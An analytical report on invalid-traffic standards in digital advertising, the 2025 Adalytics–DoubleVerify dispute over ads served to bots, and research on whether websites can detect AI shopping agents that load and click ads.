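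The threshold for errors also favours the seller. The Media Rating Council (MRC) generally treats an error as material once it reaches 5% of reported activity, although auditors can lower this for very large campaigns. A vendor that reported 0.1% invalid traffic, the rate among the ANA's advertisers, could miss another 4% without the error counting as material. In 2025 the MRC wrote that a material amount of sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) very likely goes undetected, which would mean at least 5% if it was using "material" as its standard does.

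Both readings are partly right, because they concern different kinds of traffic. For declared bots, accreditation is evidence that the net count excludes them. For disguised bots, it shows that a vendor has assessed the known kinds of fraud and built controls that auditors have tested. Buyers still can't learn from it what share of disguised bots the vendor catches, and vendors have to track the share they miss only "where known". An auditor could estimate each vendor's catch rate by sending its own disguised visits, and then publish the results. The MRC objects to publishing details that would help fraudsters, but a single annual catch rate would reveal very little.

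Companies can also leave voluntary schemes. Google and The Trade Desk have both stepped back from TAG's separate certification programme, according to *Old locks, new thieves. It's time to retire the verification rubber stamp* (Dhalluin, 2026). If the MRC made its audits much tougher, it would risk losing some of the companies it most needs to examine.

### When an AI agent visits for a person

On 8 July 2026 the MRC published guidance on AI in measurement. Most of it explains how seven existing rulebooks apply to the models that vendors use, and it suggests questions for buyers. One question is what a vendor uses as ground truth for its model. Google faced the same difficulty when it had no sample of clicks known to be valid or invalid.

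The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) also lists unresolved "grey-areas". One is how to distinguish "human-involved" exposure to ads through an AI agent, which the guidance calls "agentic validity". Another is "publisher collateral damage", in which AI crawlers raise a site's invalid rate through no fault of the publisher. If a site has 900,000 ad views by people and 100,000 by machines, its invalid rate is 10%. If AI crawlers then load 200,000 more ads, the rate rises to 25%, and buyers may avoid the site even though its human audience hasn't changed. The 2020 standard encourages vendors to report permitted crawlers separately, but only those that visit for purposes such as brand safety and measurement.

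Under the 2020 standard, how an AI agent's traffic is classified depends on how a company built the agent. An agent that declares itself, or that runs in a data centre on TAG's list, is likely to count as GIVT even if its user intends to buy something. An agent in the user's own browser passes both checks. It might still count as SIVT, which includes automated browsing from a device that people also use. But the standard's examples are hijacked devices and machines whose owners are paid for the activity, and a shopper's own agent is neither. When a person and an agent take turns in one visit, the closest rule is the one for infected computers, which requires vendors to remove the invalid activity and try to keep the valid part.

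A visit by software can be genuine commercial activity, and the current rules have no clear place for it. *When Ad Exchanges Start Calling Agentic Traffic 'Invalid'*, a blog post by the ad tech vendor Publir, makes this point. But it overstates the problem when it argues that the standards rest on an outdated distinction between humans and bots, because the MRC already counts some human clicks as invalid and refuses to certify any traffic as human.

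New rules are coming more slowly than the MRC planned. In July it expected to finish them in phases during 2026 and early 2027. On 10 November it said the first draft would go out for public comment in the first quarter of 2027 and a second by the middle of that year (Rijo, 2026, *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*). The MRC did not explain the delay. The planned subjects include "invalid traffic and validity" and ads inside AI chatbots.

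The Media Rating Council's *MRC Standard Setting Process Participation Policy* (2024) lets MRC members and audited companies help draft standards for free. Others must pay $5,000 a year and keep the discussions confidential. The policy bars journalists and financial investors. People who use agents are unlikely to have much say before the public comment period, although the rules will affect which sites admit their agents.

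### Who gains if agent visits count

When a site shows 50,000 ads to users' agents at $8.10 per thousand, $405 is at stake, most of it for the publisher. If people were watching the screen for 5,000 of those ads, the advertiser would pay $40.50 for human views and $364.50 for ads shown while no one was watching.

| | If the visits count as valid | If they count as invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Earns money from agents' visits | Serves agents without ad income |
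| Buying and selling platforms | Collect fees on the views | Lose fees where bills follow net counts |
| Advertiser paying per view | May pay for ads no person saw | Saves money if it pays on net counts |
| Advertiser tracking sales | Can connect agents' purchases with ads | Loses sight of what led to those purchases |
| People who use agents | More sites have a reason to admit their agents | More sites may block their agents |
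| Fraudsters | Can pass bots off as people's agents | Gain nothing from posing as agents |

Some publishers may already prefer to keep agents out. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) announced that, from 15 September 2026, the company's default settings for new domains would block AI agents on pages that display ads. Cloudflare provides security and delivery services for websites, so its defaults can affect many publishers who never consider whether to block agents.

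The Media Rating Council forbids vendors from crediting a sale to invalid traffic, so advertisers who track sales would lose information if agents' clicks were classed as invalid. If an agent clicked a shop's ad and bought a pair of shoes, an accredited report could not connect the sale with the ad, and the shop might stop buying an ad that works.

A single verdict for each visit therefore doesn't suit agent traffic. An advertiser who pays for views needs to know whether a person could see the ad, while one who pays for sales needs to know whether the agent was acting for a real customer. The 2020 standard offers a precedent in disclosed reward programmes, where people receive something for their activity but don't mean to distort the count. The MRC treats this activity as valid but wants vendors to report it separately. Counting agent visits separately would let advertisers decide what those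 visits are worth, provided vendors can tell an agent acting for a customer from a bot that only claims to be.

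## The 2025 dispute over companies paid to detect bots

On 28 March 2025, Adalytics published a study which found that bots had been loading thousands of brands' ads for years, sometimes while the brands seemed to be paying for bot protection. It named the verification vendors DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN, which all hold MRC accreditation for removing known bots from ad counts. The vendors' defenders replied that an ad can appear to a bot without anyone paying for the ad.

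### How the vendors earn money

DoubleVerify charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand ads it checks. The company checked 9.5 trillion ads in 2025 and earned $748 million, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

| Who pays | For what | 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | Checks before they buy an ad | $427 million |
| Advertisers | Checks after they buy it | $250 million |
| Publishers, exchanges and other sellers | Checks on the ad space they sell | $71 million |

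DoubleVerify's average fee is about 7 cents per thousand ads, calculated by dividing advertisers' payments by the number of ads. For 100,000 machine views, an advertiser would pay $810 at the ANA's average price, and DoubleVerify would collect a fee of about $7. That fee gives DoubleVerify little reason to overlook machines, since its 100 largest customers each pay an average of $4.5 million a year.

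The company does depend on volume, though. Its advertiser revenue grew by 9% in the third quarter of 2026 because it checked 11% more ads, even as its fee per thousand fell by 2%, according to Rijo (2026), in *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*. Another vendor, FouAnalytics, now offers unlimited checks for a flat $2 million a year, so it earns nothing extra from machine views.

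DoubleVerify's dependence on the ad platforms is more worrying than the fee for its pre-bid checks. When an advertiser uses these checks, the buying platform collects the fee, keeps a share and reports how much the advertiser used the service. The platform can therefore earn money from both an ad and the filter meant to keep that ad away from bots. It also has a lot of control over how the service runs. Some platforms offer competing tools, often at much lower prices or for free, and some are DoubleVerify's customers because they advertise too.

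IAS also sells to both sides, with separate tools for advertisers and publishers. According to the Media Rating Council, HUMAN sells its audited pre-bid product to buying and selling platforms, not to advertisers or their agencies. The companies whose traffic HUMAN checks therefore pay for the checks. This may be harmless, since a platform that wants to block bots needs to buy detection from someone, but advertisers have no contract under which they could demand better results.

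Adalytics has a commercial interest too. It sells an ad transparency service that competes with DoubleVerify (Tushnet, 2026, *Despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*). In February 2025, Adalytics said on its website that it released "thought leadership" partly to attract new clients. White Ops, now HUMAN, had used its botnet research in the same way.

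### What Adalytics could see

The study grew out of work for large advertisers, some of which told Adalytics they were spending millions of dollars a year to avoid bots. Adalytics wrote that log files and invoices "suggested" that ad companies had billed advertisers for ads shown to declared bots. Some ads were reportedly shown to a bot run by the same verification vendor that the advertiser was paying to help it avoid bots.

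For the study itself, Adalytics used three collections of web visits made entirely by bots:

- **HTTP Archive**, whose declared bot was already on the industry's shared list.
- **URLScan.io**, a tool that security researchers use to examine websites. By default it presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.
- **An unnamed crawler**, which belongs to a company that Adalytics did not identify and which does not declare itself.

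None of these bots was designed to commit ad fraud. Together they visited more than two million websites over more than seven years. AdExchanger reported that Adalytics analysed the source code of millions of ads that bots received between 2019 and 2025.

The code could show which brand an ad was for and which platforms had handled the sale. It sometimes contained traces of a verification vendor. The US Navy's ads, for example, contained the text "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance", which Adalytics took as a sign that the Navy was using DoubleVerify's bot filter.

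Every visitor in the Adalytics study was a bot, so Adalytics had a sample of traffic known to be invalid, which Google lacked in 2006. This makes the study good evidence that platforms served ads to bots. But because the sample included no human visitors, it can't show what share of an advertiser's views went to bots.

Google's ad server for publishers had delivered millions of ads from thousands of advertisers to the bots, including some running in Google's own data centres. Many of the platforms that served ads to bots had publicly said that they worked with HUMAN to prevent this. Google and The Trade Desk had even served ads for their own products to bots, sometimes wasting their own ad space or money.

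Adalytics could also see how IAS's publisher tool classified some individual visits. The tool labelled 17% of the declared bots as valid human traffic, and 77% of the bots that didn't declare themselves. It sometimes labelled the same visit as both human and bot. In other cases it correctly identified a bot, but the bot still received ads from advertisers who appeared to be using IAS's tools.

Some publishers consistently showed no ads to HTTP Archive's bot, so it was possible to turn a declared bot away.

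Adalytics was more cautious about blame, warning in a passage the Media Rating Council later quoted that it can be difficult to tell who was "responsible" for showing an ad to a bot. One company may correctly identify the bot and tell a second company, which then ignores the information.

### DoubleVerify's reply

DoubleVerify (2025) called the study inaccurate and misleading. It said advertisers don't pay for general invalid traffic (GIVT), because any that gets past the pre-bid filter is removed from the billable count after the ad appears. It also reviewed 115 examples from the study.

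| Result of DoubleVerify's review | Examples |
|---|---|
| No sign that DoubleVerify had measured the ad | 62 |
| Records found, and every view marked invalid after the ad appeared | 43 |
| Records too old to check | 10 |

More than 90% of the examples in Adalytics's study came from URLScan, a scanner that doesn't declare itself by default, although Adalytics had described the study as the largest analysis of "declared bot traffic" in digital advertising. URLScan's chief executive told DoubleVerify that announcing the scanner would defeat its purpose. According to DoubleVerify, every example that mentioned the company's "source code" involved URLScan, so none showed its filter missing a bot that had identified itself.

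DoubleVerify also said the code was not its own. A buying platform had written the "BotAvoidance" text, which in at least one case appeared even though the advertiser had never switched on the filter. Other examples came from test campaigns, or from platforms where the filter couldn't check user agents or the advertiser hadn't activated that check. Some advertisers deliberately let bots load their ads, for instance to test them, and later remove those views from the count.

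These are strong objections to what the study implied about DoubleVerify. They are a much weaker defence of the platforms, because HTTP Archive's bot identifies itself as a bot and still received ads. DoubleVerify's 90% figure also covers only the published examples, a tiny part of the millions of ads Adalytics analysed.

The 43 matched examples support DoubleVerify's claim that it recognized the bots, but outsiders can't check its records. The examples show only that it recognized the bots after the ads had appeared, while an advertiser who paid for a pre-bid filter wanted to know before bidding.

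The 62 examples without a match are harder to interpret. Tushnet notes that DoubleVerify sells its pre-bid and post-serve services separately. If an advertiser had bought only the pre-bid filter, DoubleVerify would have had no later count to remove a bot's view from. DoubleVerify says it found no tags, signals or events of its own in these examples, which may rule this out. But it doesn't explain whether it also searched its pre-bid records.

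DoubleVerify's own figures suggest that the pre-bid filter works well, though how well depends on customers' settings. The company says the filter reduces views by known bots by 75% to 98%. It also estimates that fewer than 0.3% of all ad views involve GIVT that, for technical reasons, it can't filter before the sale. For an advertiser who spends $10 million, that would be less than $30,000 worth of ads if these views cost the average price.

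DoubleVerify says its filter is mainly valuable against bots that lists can't catch, including undeclared bots such as URLScan and bots built for fraud. The study included undeclared bots but none built for fraud, so it doesn't measure how well the filter works against fraud. Advertisers are least able to check that part of the service, so they have to take it largely on trust.

### Detecting a bot and deciding what to do about it

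The Media Rating Council replied on 11 April, arguing that the study blamed vendors for decisions they don't make. A platform can get classifications from DoubleVerify and HUMAN by downloading a file of addresses and devices known to produce invalid traffic, or by sending a query. The buying or selling platform then decides whether to trade.

A platform can check all, some or none of a visitor's IP address, user agent and device identifier against the vendor's data. HUMAN's audited service doesn't block anything itself. DoubleVerify can stop an ad from displaying after the sale if the customer requests it, but the Council found that it does this for only a small percentage of ads.

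The Council added that a platform may mark a visit as invalid before the sale and still serve the ad to avoid alerting a fraudster. It suggested that this practice might account for a large majority of what Adalytics observed, but gave no figures. The bots' records alone couldn't confirm or refute this, because they would look the same whether an ad was served by mistake or served on purpose and later removed from the count.

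The Council was right that Adalytics couldn't see these decisions, but its argument also weakens the vendors' marketing. DoubleVerify claims that its pre-bid service filters out 99% of general invalid traffic. If platforms can ignore DoubleVerify's classifications, the company can promise that result only on platforms that act on nearly all of them.

The Media Rating Council's (MRC) audits don't fill the gap, because the MRC had not tested Adalytics' individual examples. It encouraged the vendors to tell clients, and perhaps the public, how they had classified each one. At the time, the MRC had not accredited IAS's pre-bid detection or the IAS publisher tool whose labels Adalytics had read. Its auditors had therefore not examined the product that produced the high error rates.

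### Who paid for the bots' ads

Neither side has published records that would settle whether advertisers paid for the ads shown to bots. Adalytics saw invoices from some of its clients, but its three collections of bot visits show only that ads loaded. AdExchanger noted at the time that it wasn't clear whether the affected advertisers had paid for them. Adalytics later told the court that its report never stated or implied that DoubleVerify's customers "were actually billed for specific ads" shown to bots, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*.

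DoubleVerify's answer depends on its "billable" counts, but a platform may bill advertisers based on a different count. DoubleVerify can show that it marked a view as invalid, but checking whether the advertiser ultimately paid for that view requires the invoice and any later credits.

DoubleVerify's label for a bot also affects whether the advertiser has to ask for its money back. DoubleVerify automatically removes general invalid traffic from the billable count, but for malicious traffic it notifies customers so that they can ask publishers for a refund. In a hypothetical case where bots load a million ads at $8.10 per thousand and DoubleVerify classes 10% of those views as malicious, it would remove $7,290 worth of views from the count, and the advertiser would have to reclaim the other $810. Few advertisers would bother if the views came from hundreds of publishers.

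Nearly 80% of the matched examples were labeled "GIVT – Headless Browser", meaning a browser that runs without a visible window. The rest fell into other categories of general or sophisticated invalid traffic. DoubleVerify's statement that advertisers don't pay for general invalid traffic doesn't cover any examples it classed as sophisticated.

A fair test would follow the same ads through four sets of records: the bot's visit, the vendor's label and when it was applied, the platform's decision, and the advertiser's final invoice after refunds. An advertiser could run this test by sending a bot that identifies itself as one to pages where its own ads are likely to appear. It would then need only the labeling records from the vendor and the decision records from the platform.

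### Lawsuits, letters and new owners

Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on the day the study appeared. The questions he wanted investigated included whether the three vendors had claimed that they could prevent ads from being served to declared bots, and whether they received the user agent during ad auctions (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2025). He sent a similar letter to the US attorney general, according to MediaPost's *Lawmaker Seeks Probe Of Ad-Fraud Verification Firms*.

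Two other senators had already written to DoubleVerify and IAS in February, but about a different Adalytics report, on ads appearing on websites known to host child sexual abuse material (Marketing Brew's *Legislators ask DoubleVerify, IAS for answers after new report* (2025)). In 2026 the FTC issued an order against the largest ad agencies over agreements on brand-safety standards and political criteria for placing ads. The order did not address Warner's questions about bots.

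DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025 for defamation and false advertising, among other claims. Adalytics called the suit an attempt by a large company to shut down criticism of its industry (MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*). On 27 April 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang allowed most of the case to continue and dismissed the claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relationships.

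Billing was central to the ruling. Judge Chuang found it plausible that readers would take the sentence about log files and invoices to refer to DoubleVerify. The study's disclaimers didn't change that finding, because they never specifically denied the implication. The ruling doesn't establish that the study was wrong, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Tushnet's summary describes Judge Chuang as somewhat sceptical, partly because DoubleVerify hadn't alleged that any significant number of its customers advertise without its pre-bid filter.

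Shareholders sued DoubleVerify as well. One group filed a securities class action on 22 May 2025 (Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, 2025) and dropped it that December but kept the right to sue again. Earlier in the same month, another shareholder had filed a *Verified Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2025), a suit brought on the company's behalf. It alleges that DoubleVerify overbilled customers for ads shown to declared bots, according to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims*. The complaint cites Adalytics' study and press coverage of it, so the allegation isn't independent evidence of overbilling.

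DoubleVerify seems to have lost few customers in 2025 despite a widely reported accusation that it missed bots. Its revenue grew by 14% that year, and it kept over 95% of its advertiser revenue from the year before. Customers may have accepted its explanation or valued its other services, such as keeping ads away from unsuitable content. They may also have had no better way to compare vendors.

The two largest vendors have changed owners. The investment firm Novacap bought IAS for $1.9 billion and took it private, and IAS named a new chief executive in July 2026 (PPC Land, *Criteo takeover bid reshapes an adtech industry already in flux*). Nielsen completed its $2.15 billion purchase of DoubleVerify in November (Manfredi 2026, *Nielsen Closes $2.15 Billion DoubleVerify Acquisition*). DoubleVerify will keep its name and operate separately from Nielsen's other businesses.

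AdExchanger's *Nielsen Is Acquiring DoubleVerify For $2.15 Billion* argues that IAS can still credibly call itself independent, because its owner has no stake in the ad supply chain, while Nielsen will have to convince advertisers that DoubleVerify is unbiased. Nielsen's audience figures help set the price of US television advertising, so Nielsen could lose a media company's business if DoubleVerify reported a lot of invalid traffic there. There is no evidence yet that this risk has influenced any results. But DoubleVerify will stop publishing its accounts, so outsiders will no longer see how much of its revenue comes from the companies whose ads it checks.

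The vendors' ownership has changed more than their products. IAS has since received MRC accreditation for a pre-bid service. In 2025, DoubleVerify launched tools that help advertisers identify AI agents and measure how those agents interact with ads. Neither change requires a buying platform to act on what a vendor finds.

### Which fault the evidence supports

A bot can receive an ad because the vendor failed to recognize it, or because nobody acted on a correct label. These failures may occur because the vendor is lenient towards companies that pay it, or because buyers prefer reports with little invalid traffic.

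The evidence of poor detection is strongest for IAS's publisher tool. If Adalytics read the labels correctly, the tool labeled 17% of declared bots as human, which is a bad result because checking a declared bot against a list is about the easiest test. The 77% figure is less damning because those bots didn't declare themselves. The matched examples are evidence against poor detection by DoubleVerify, but they rely on the company's own account. The study didn't observe HUMAN's labels, so it can't show whether HUMAN missed the bots or its customers ignored its warnings.

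The study's strongest evidence is for a failure to act on correct labels. IAS's tool sometimes identified a bot that still received ads, and platforms kept serving ads to HTTP Archive's bot even though it had been on a shared list for years. Some platforms may not have received the user agent, and others may have served the ads deliberately without charging for them. But where the advertiser did pay, better detection would have made no difference, because the information was already available. The platform could have refused the sale, but it earned a fee by going ahead.

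The vendors' accounts and contracts show that companies often pay the vendor that checks their traffic, but not that these payments changed any of the vendor's findings. Experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that such payments can affect findings, but Adalytics didn't test for this. A researcher could send the same bots to publishers that pay a vendor and to similar publishers that don't, then compare how often the vendor labels the bots as human. If it consistently did so more often for publishers that pay, that would be good evidence of bias.

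There is even less evidence that buyers preferred low bot counts. Some advertisers were paying millions to avoid bots and were surprised by what Adalytics found, which suggests that they wanted bots to be caught. Agencies may feel differently, since a high bot count makes the ads they bought look like a bad purchase. DoubleVerify acknowledges that agencies have a lot of control over which vendor checks a campaign. To find out whether agencies favour lenient vendors, a researcher would need to know which vendors they dropped and how much invalid traffic those vendors had been reporting.

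## AI agents that load and click ads

An AI agent may be shopping for a person, unlike the bots in Adalytics' study, so an ad it receives is not necessarily wasted as theirs were. For example, a runner might ask an agent to find trail shoes for under $120 and order the best pair. The agent would run a search, open several results, including some ads, and compare them. *Managing Your Ads in a World of Agents*, a guide from the marketing company Search Atlas, describes a test in which ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's agentic browser, clicked on a sponsored result when prompted. The test shows that such clicks can happen, but not how common they are.

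Ads also load without a click. An agent like the runner's controls a real browser, so the ads on a page load as they would for a person, and the view count goes up. Some of these agents work from screenshots, where the ads are visible, while others read the page's underlying code. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found that when the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity look up a page to answer a question, they typically use simple requests that run none of its scripts. Most display ads need those scripts, so these visits rarely produce an ad view.

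The runner's agent is automated traffic, but it isn't fraud. No publisher sent it to earn money, no competitor sent it to use up an ad budget, and a shop may well get an order. Along the way, though, the agent may load dozens of ads that nobody looks at.

### How much agent traffic there is

MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* reports that HUMAN saw traffic from AI agents grow by 7,851% in 2025, from a very low level to about 80 times as much. Training crawlers, which collect text for AI models, still made up 67.5% of AI traffic.

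The share that comes from agents is less clear. HUMAN's chief executive, Stu Solomon, told MediaPost that about 2% of the online traffic the company observed was agentic. ClickFortify, which sells click-fraud protection, gives HUMAN's figure as about 1.7% of AI traffic, which would be a far smaller share of all visits.

DataDome, another detection company, counts requests to more than 75,000 customer sites. From July 2025 to June 2026, people made 73.4% of these requests and AI systems made 1.25%, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026). The 1.25% includes agents, agentic browsers and AI crawlers. If agents made up only 1.7% of it, they would account for about one request in 4,700. This estimate is rough because it combines two companies' data and leaves out any agents that DataDome mistook for people.

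Cloudflare found that bots of every kind made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). DataDome put all automated traffic at about 26.5%. Rijo attributes the gap mainly to where the companies measure. Cloudflare counts requests as they reach its network, while about 60% of DataDome's customers have another service that filters out some bots before they reach DataDome.

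These figures don't count ads. *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026), a HUMAN blog post, comes closest, reporting that the company sees tens of millions of AI-associated bid requests a week. The 3ve botnet produced at least 3 billion a day. If advertisers bought 50 million views a week at the ANA's average price of $8.10 per thousand, they would spend $405,000 a week, but many bid requests never lead to a sale. The known sums are therefore still small, although HUMAN can't count agents it doesn't recognize.

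HUMAN, DataDome and Cloudflare all sell protection against bots, so alarming growth helps their business. Azad and Waters are more persuasive when they say, against that interest, that agents are not currently a primary driver of abuse compared with established kinds of fraud.

### How companies class and bill agent visits

HUMAN sorts agents by whether they identify themselves. It counts declared agents, including those from every major provider, as general invalid traffic (GIVT), and undeclared or deceptive automation as sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT). HUMAN would therefore class the runner's agent as invalid whether or not it identified itself, even if it ordered the shoes. The Media Rating Council has not yet settled what it calls "agentic validity", so HUMAN is applying categories that predate agents acting for real customers.

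Google's help pages on invalid traffic and invalid clicks don't mention AI agents, so advertisers have to rely on more general wording. *Invalid clicks* lists clicks from "automated tools", and another version of the page excludes clicks without "genuine user interest" because they "provide little or no value". As with Google's definition of invalid traffic, it isn't clear whether this wording covers the runner's agent, whose click may well be valuable. *Prevent invalid clicks and impressions*, Google's page for publishers, contrasts risky activity with "normal use by users", which could come to include shopping through agents if enough people do it.

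In practice, the shop doesn't pay if Google's filters identify the agent's click as automated. If the agent works in the runner's own browser and Google mistakes it for the runner, the shop pays as usual. ClickFortify says that Google mostly doesn't charge for agents' clicks, but that can only be true of the agents Google catches. Some are easy to catch. Fayolle and colleagues found, for example, that ChatGPT Agent identifies itself in its page requests.

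Google can also remove a click but still count the sale that followed it. According to its help page, advertisers may occasionally see more conversions than clicks for this reason. Suppose the runner's agent clicks an ad that costs $1.50 and buys shoes on which the shop makes $30. If Google marks the click as invalid, the shop keeps the $30 and pays nothing for the ad. Google loses the $1.50 unless it can spend the shop's money on another click.

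Google therefore has a financial reason to count agents' clicks as valid, whether or not they lead to sales. Advertisers have a reason to want all these clicks classed as invalid, even the useful ones, as long as the agents can still reach their shops. Neither side's preference is good evidence of what the clicks are worth.

### What an agent's click is worth

Mark Zagorski of DoubleVerify argues in AdExchanger's *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human* that agents acting for real consumers are a "legitimate, high-intent audience". Zagorski still considers most bot traffic a problem, but thinks the term "invalid traffic" no longer covers everything machines do. The article proposes that agents identify themselves, that independent companies verify them, and that the industry measure them separately. DoubleVerify sells verification and would benefit from all three changes.

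The main objection, from Azad and Waters, is that agents may summarize a page or compare products without following a shopper's usual path, and in many cases produce no meaningful engagement or sales. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that agents can't yet participate fully in the online economy because nobody has solved payments and liability.

The disagreement is largely about how often an agent's click leads to a sale, and neither Zagorski nor Azad and Waters give a rate. Suppose the shop makes $30 on each pair and 3% of the people who click its ad buy one. A person's click is then worth 90 cents. If agents buy 1% of the time, their clicks are worth 30 cents, and a shop that pays 90 cents for each loses money on them. At 5%, their clicks are worth $1.50. Either rate is plausible, because an agent may open many more pages than a person would, but it may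 also have been told to buy.

Sales records could make agents look less useful than they are. A runner's agent might find shoes through an ad, and the runner might buy them later on a phone. The shop would see an agent that clicked and left, then a person who bought without clicking an ad. The shop would need to connect the two visits to measure the agent's value fairly.

### Tests of whether websites can spot agents

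A shop can't price agents' clicks separately unless someone can tell them apart from people's clicks. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested whether agents can be recognized, using a website that recorded how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, along with technical details of their browsers. Fifty-six students and seven agents, including ChatGPT Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, each booked a flight, shopped and wrote a forum post. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

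The classifier had to identify each visitor as a particular agent or a person. Using browser details alone, it had an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means no missed or false identifications. Many of its mistakes occurred because several agents had identical browser details. Using behaviour alone, it scored above 0.999, partly because people typed more slowly and much less regularly than the agents. Using both, it made no mistakes.

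Wang and colleagues then turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and had the agents repeat the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in its directory of verified bots, so the block probably relied on Manus identifying itself. The comparison is a little unfair to Cloudflare, because the researchers had trained their classifier on these seven agents, while the free controls are aimed mainly at crawlers and AI assistants. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid products.

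The classifier did worse on tasks it hadn't seen. When the researchers trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone, and between 0.93 and 0.97 with browser details added.

Many existing detectors classify visitors only as human or bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four classifiers of this kind and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three classified 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the sessions as human. The fourth classified none as human, but the researchers thought this result was coincidental and might not be reliable.

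Choudhary and colleagues then added a third class for agents. Three types of classifier, each trained ten times on different samples, now recognized every agent session. These classifiers were also trained on agent sessions, so the third class wasn't the only change. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a human-or-bot classifier would catch agents too if it were trained to label them as bots. The third class lets a website treat agents and bots differently, which a shop would need to do if it wanted orders from agents.

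Fayolle and colleagues tried to identify visitors without watching their behaviour. They sent six agents and several older automation tools to websites with different defences. Using a classifier that combined network and browser signals, they could identify all the tools, and the classifier named the right kind of visitor 99.3% of the time. But OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past every defence in the test when they ran on one of Anthropic's models.

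### Which agent, and which model

An ad network that wanted to charge different prices for different agents would need to know which agent had clicked. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents with people and three traditional crawlers. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents looked almost the same at the network level but differed in how they used the mouse and keyboard. A classifier that included behaviour identified every agent and person correctly. The classifier was much less reliable early in a visit, with an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests. The study didn't test whether it would still work after the agents' makers updated them.

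The same agent can also run on different AI models. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 14 models clicked, scrolled and typed while looking up facts on Wikipedia and shopping on Amazon. All the models used the same agent framework, the software that lets a model operate a browser. A classifier recognized the easiest model to identify with an F1 score of 0.96 and the hardest with 0.45. Guessing would have scored about 0.07.

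The classifier trained on one framework did little better than chance on a second. Training it on both frameworks brought the average score to between 0.74 and 0.81. It was also poor at flagging models that weren't in its training data. For example, the model it recognized best after training was among the hardest to flag as unfamiliar when left out of training.

Lugoloobi and colleagues treat identifying an agent's model as a security risk, because a malicious website could choose an attack that works on that model. Identifying the model is of limited use for billing, because a shop wants to know whether someone sent the agent to buy shoes and can't learn that from the model's name.

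### From the laboratory to an ad auction

The near-perfect scores come from small, controlled tests, and the human side is the weaker half of most of them.

| Study | Agents | Agent sessions | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | 7,000 | 546 sessions by 56 students |
| Choudhary and colleagues | 1 | 1,025 | Recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 | Part of 1,383 visits, which also include people and older tools | The researchers' own visits from two computers |
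| Kang and colleagues | 6 | 180 | 30 participants |

Solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from bots, is not much like shopping. Choudhary and colleagues repeated their test without the signals that depended on the task and still recognized every agent. However, their bots were simulated, and two of the six researchers work at the company Kontext.

These samples are too small to show how often a detector would wrongly flag people. Wang and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged none of about 109 human sessions, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. At that rate, a site with a million human visits would wrongly flag about 27,000 of them. The true rate may be far lower, but agents are so rare that even a 0.1% rate could flag more people than agents. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which bot detection systems misclassified 7% to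 15% of real traffic.

Behaviour also takes time to observe. In Wang and colleagues' test, accuracy levelled off after about one minute with all the signals and about three minutes with behaviour alone. Both are far too slow for an ad auction, so behavioural detection can't keep ads off the first page an agent opens, but it could be used to correct the count or the bill afterwards.

The publisher can watch behaviour on its own pages, and the shop can watch visitors who arrive from an ad, but a buying platform can do neither. Fayolle and colleagues' classifier was right only 59.6% of the time when it was given just the visitor's IP address information, partly because people and local agents shared the same networks in the test.

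### What the vendors' own tests leave out

In June 2026, DataDome sent ten test bots to the homepages of 21,491 popular websites. Of these sites, 65.3% let all ten through without a block or a challenge, and only 2.4% stopped all ten. The sample is far larger than any in the academic studies, but the test didn't measure detection, because a site might recognize a bot and still let it in. A shop, for instance, may leave its homepage open and guard its login page. DataDome also sells bot protection, so it has a commercial interest in showing that sites lack it.

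When Resemble AI launched its own agent detector in October 2026, it said the detector caught at least 98.8% of disguised agents, while six widely used tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8%. The company named the six tools, but Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, notes that it didn't give the sample size, the list of agents or how often its detector flags people as machines.

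The last omission matters most because a detector can catch every agent by flagging every visitor. When Choudhary and colleagues limited a classifier to a single signal, it did exactly this. It caught 100% of the agents, but only a third of the visitors it flagged were agents. Resemble AI's detector may be much better, but its catch rate alone isn't enough to tell.

### Better detectors or more use of them

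What websites buy and use is the main limit on detecting known agents on their own pages. Separate research groups recognized the agents they tested using standard types of classifier and signals that an ordinary website can collect. Wang and colleagues have released their code, as have Kang and colleagues. But Cloudflare's free controls stopped only one agent in seven, and most of the sites in DataDome's test stopped nothing. Some of those sites may want agents to visit, but they would still need to recognize them to report the agents' ad views separately.

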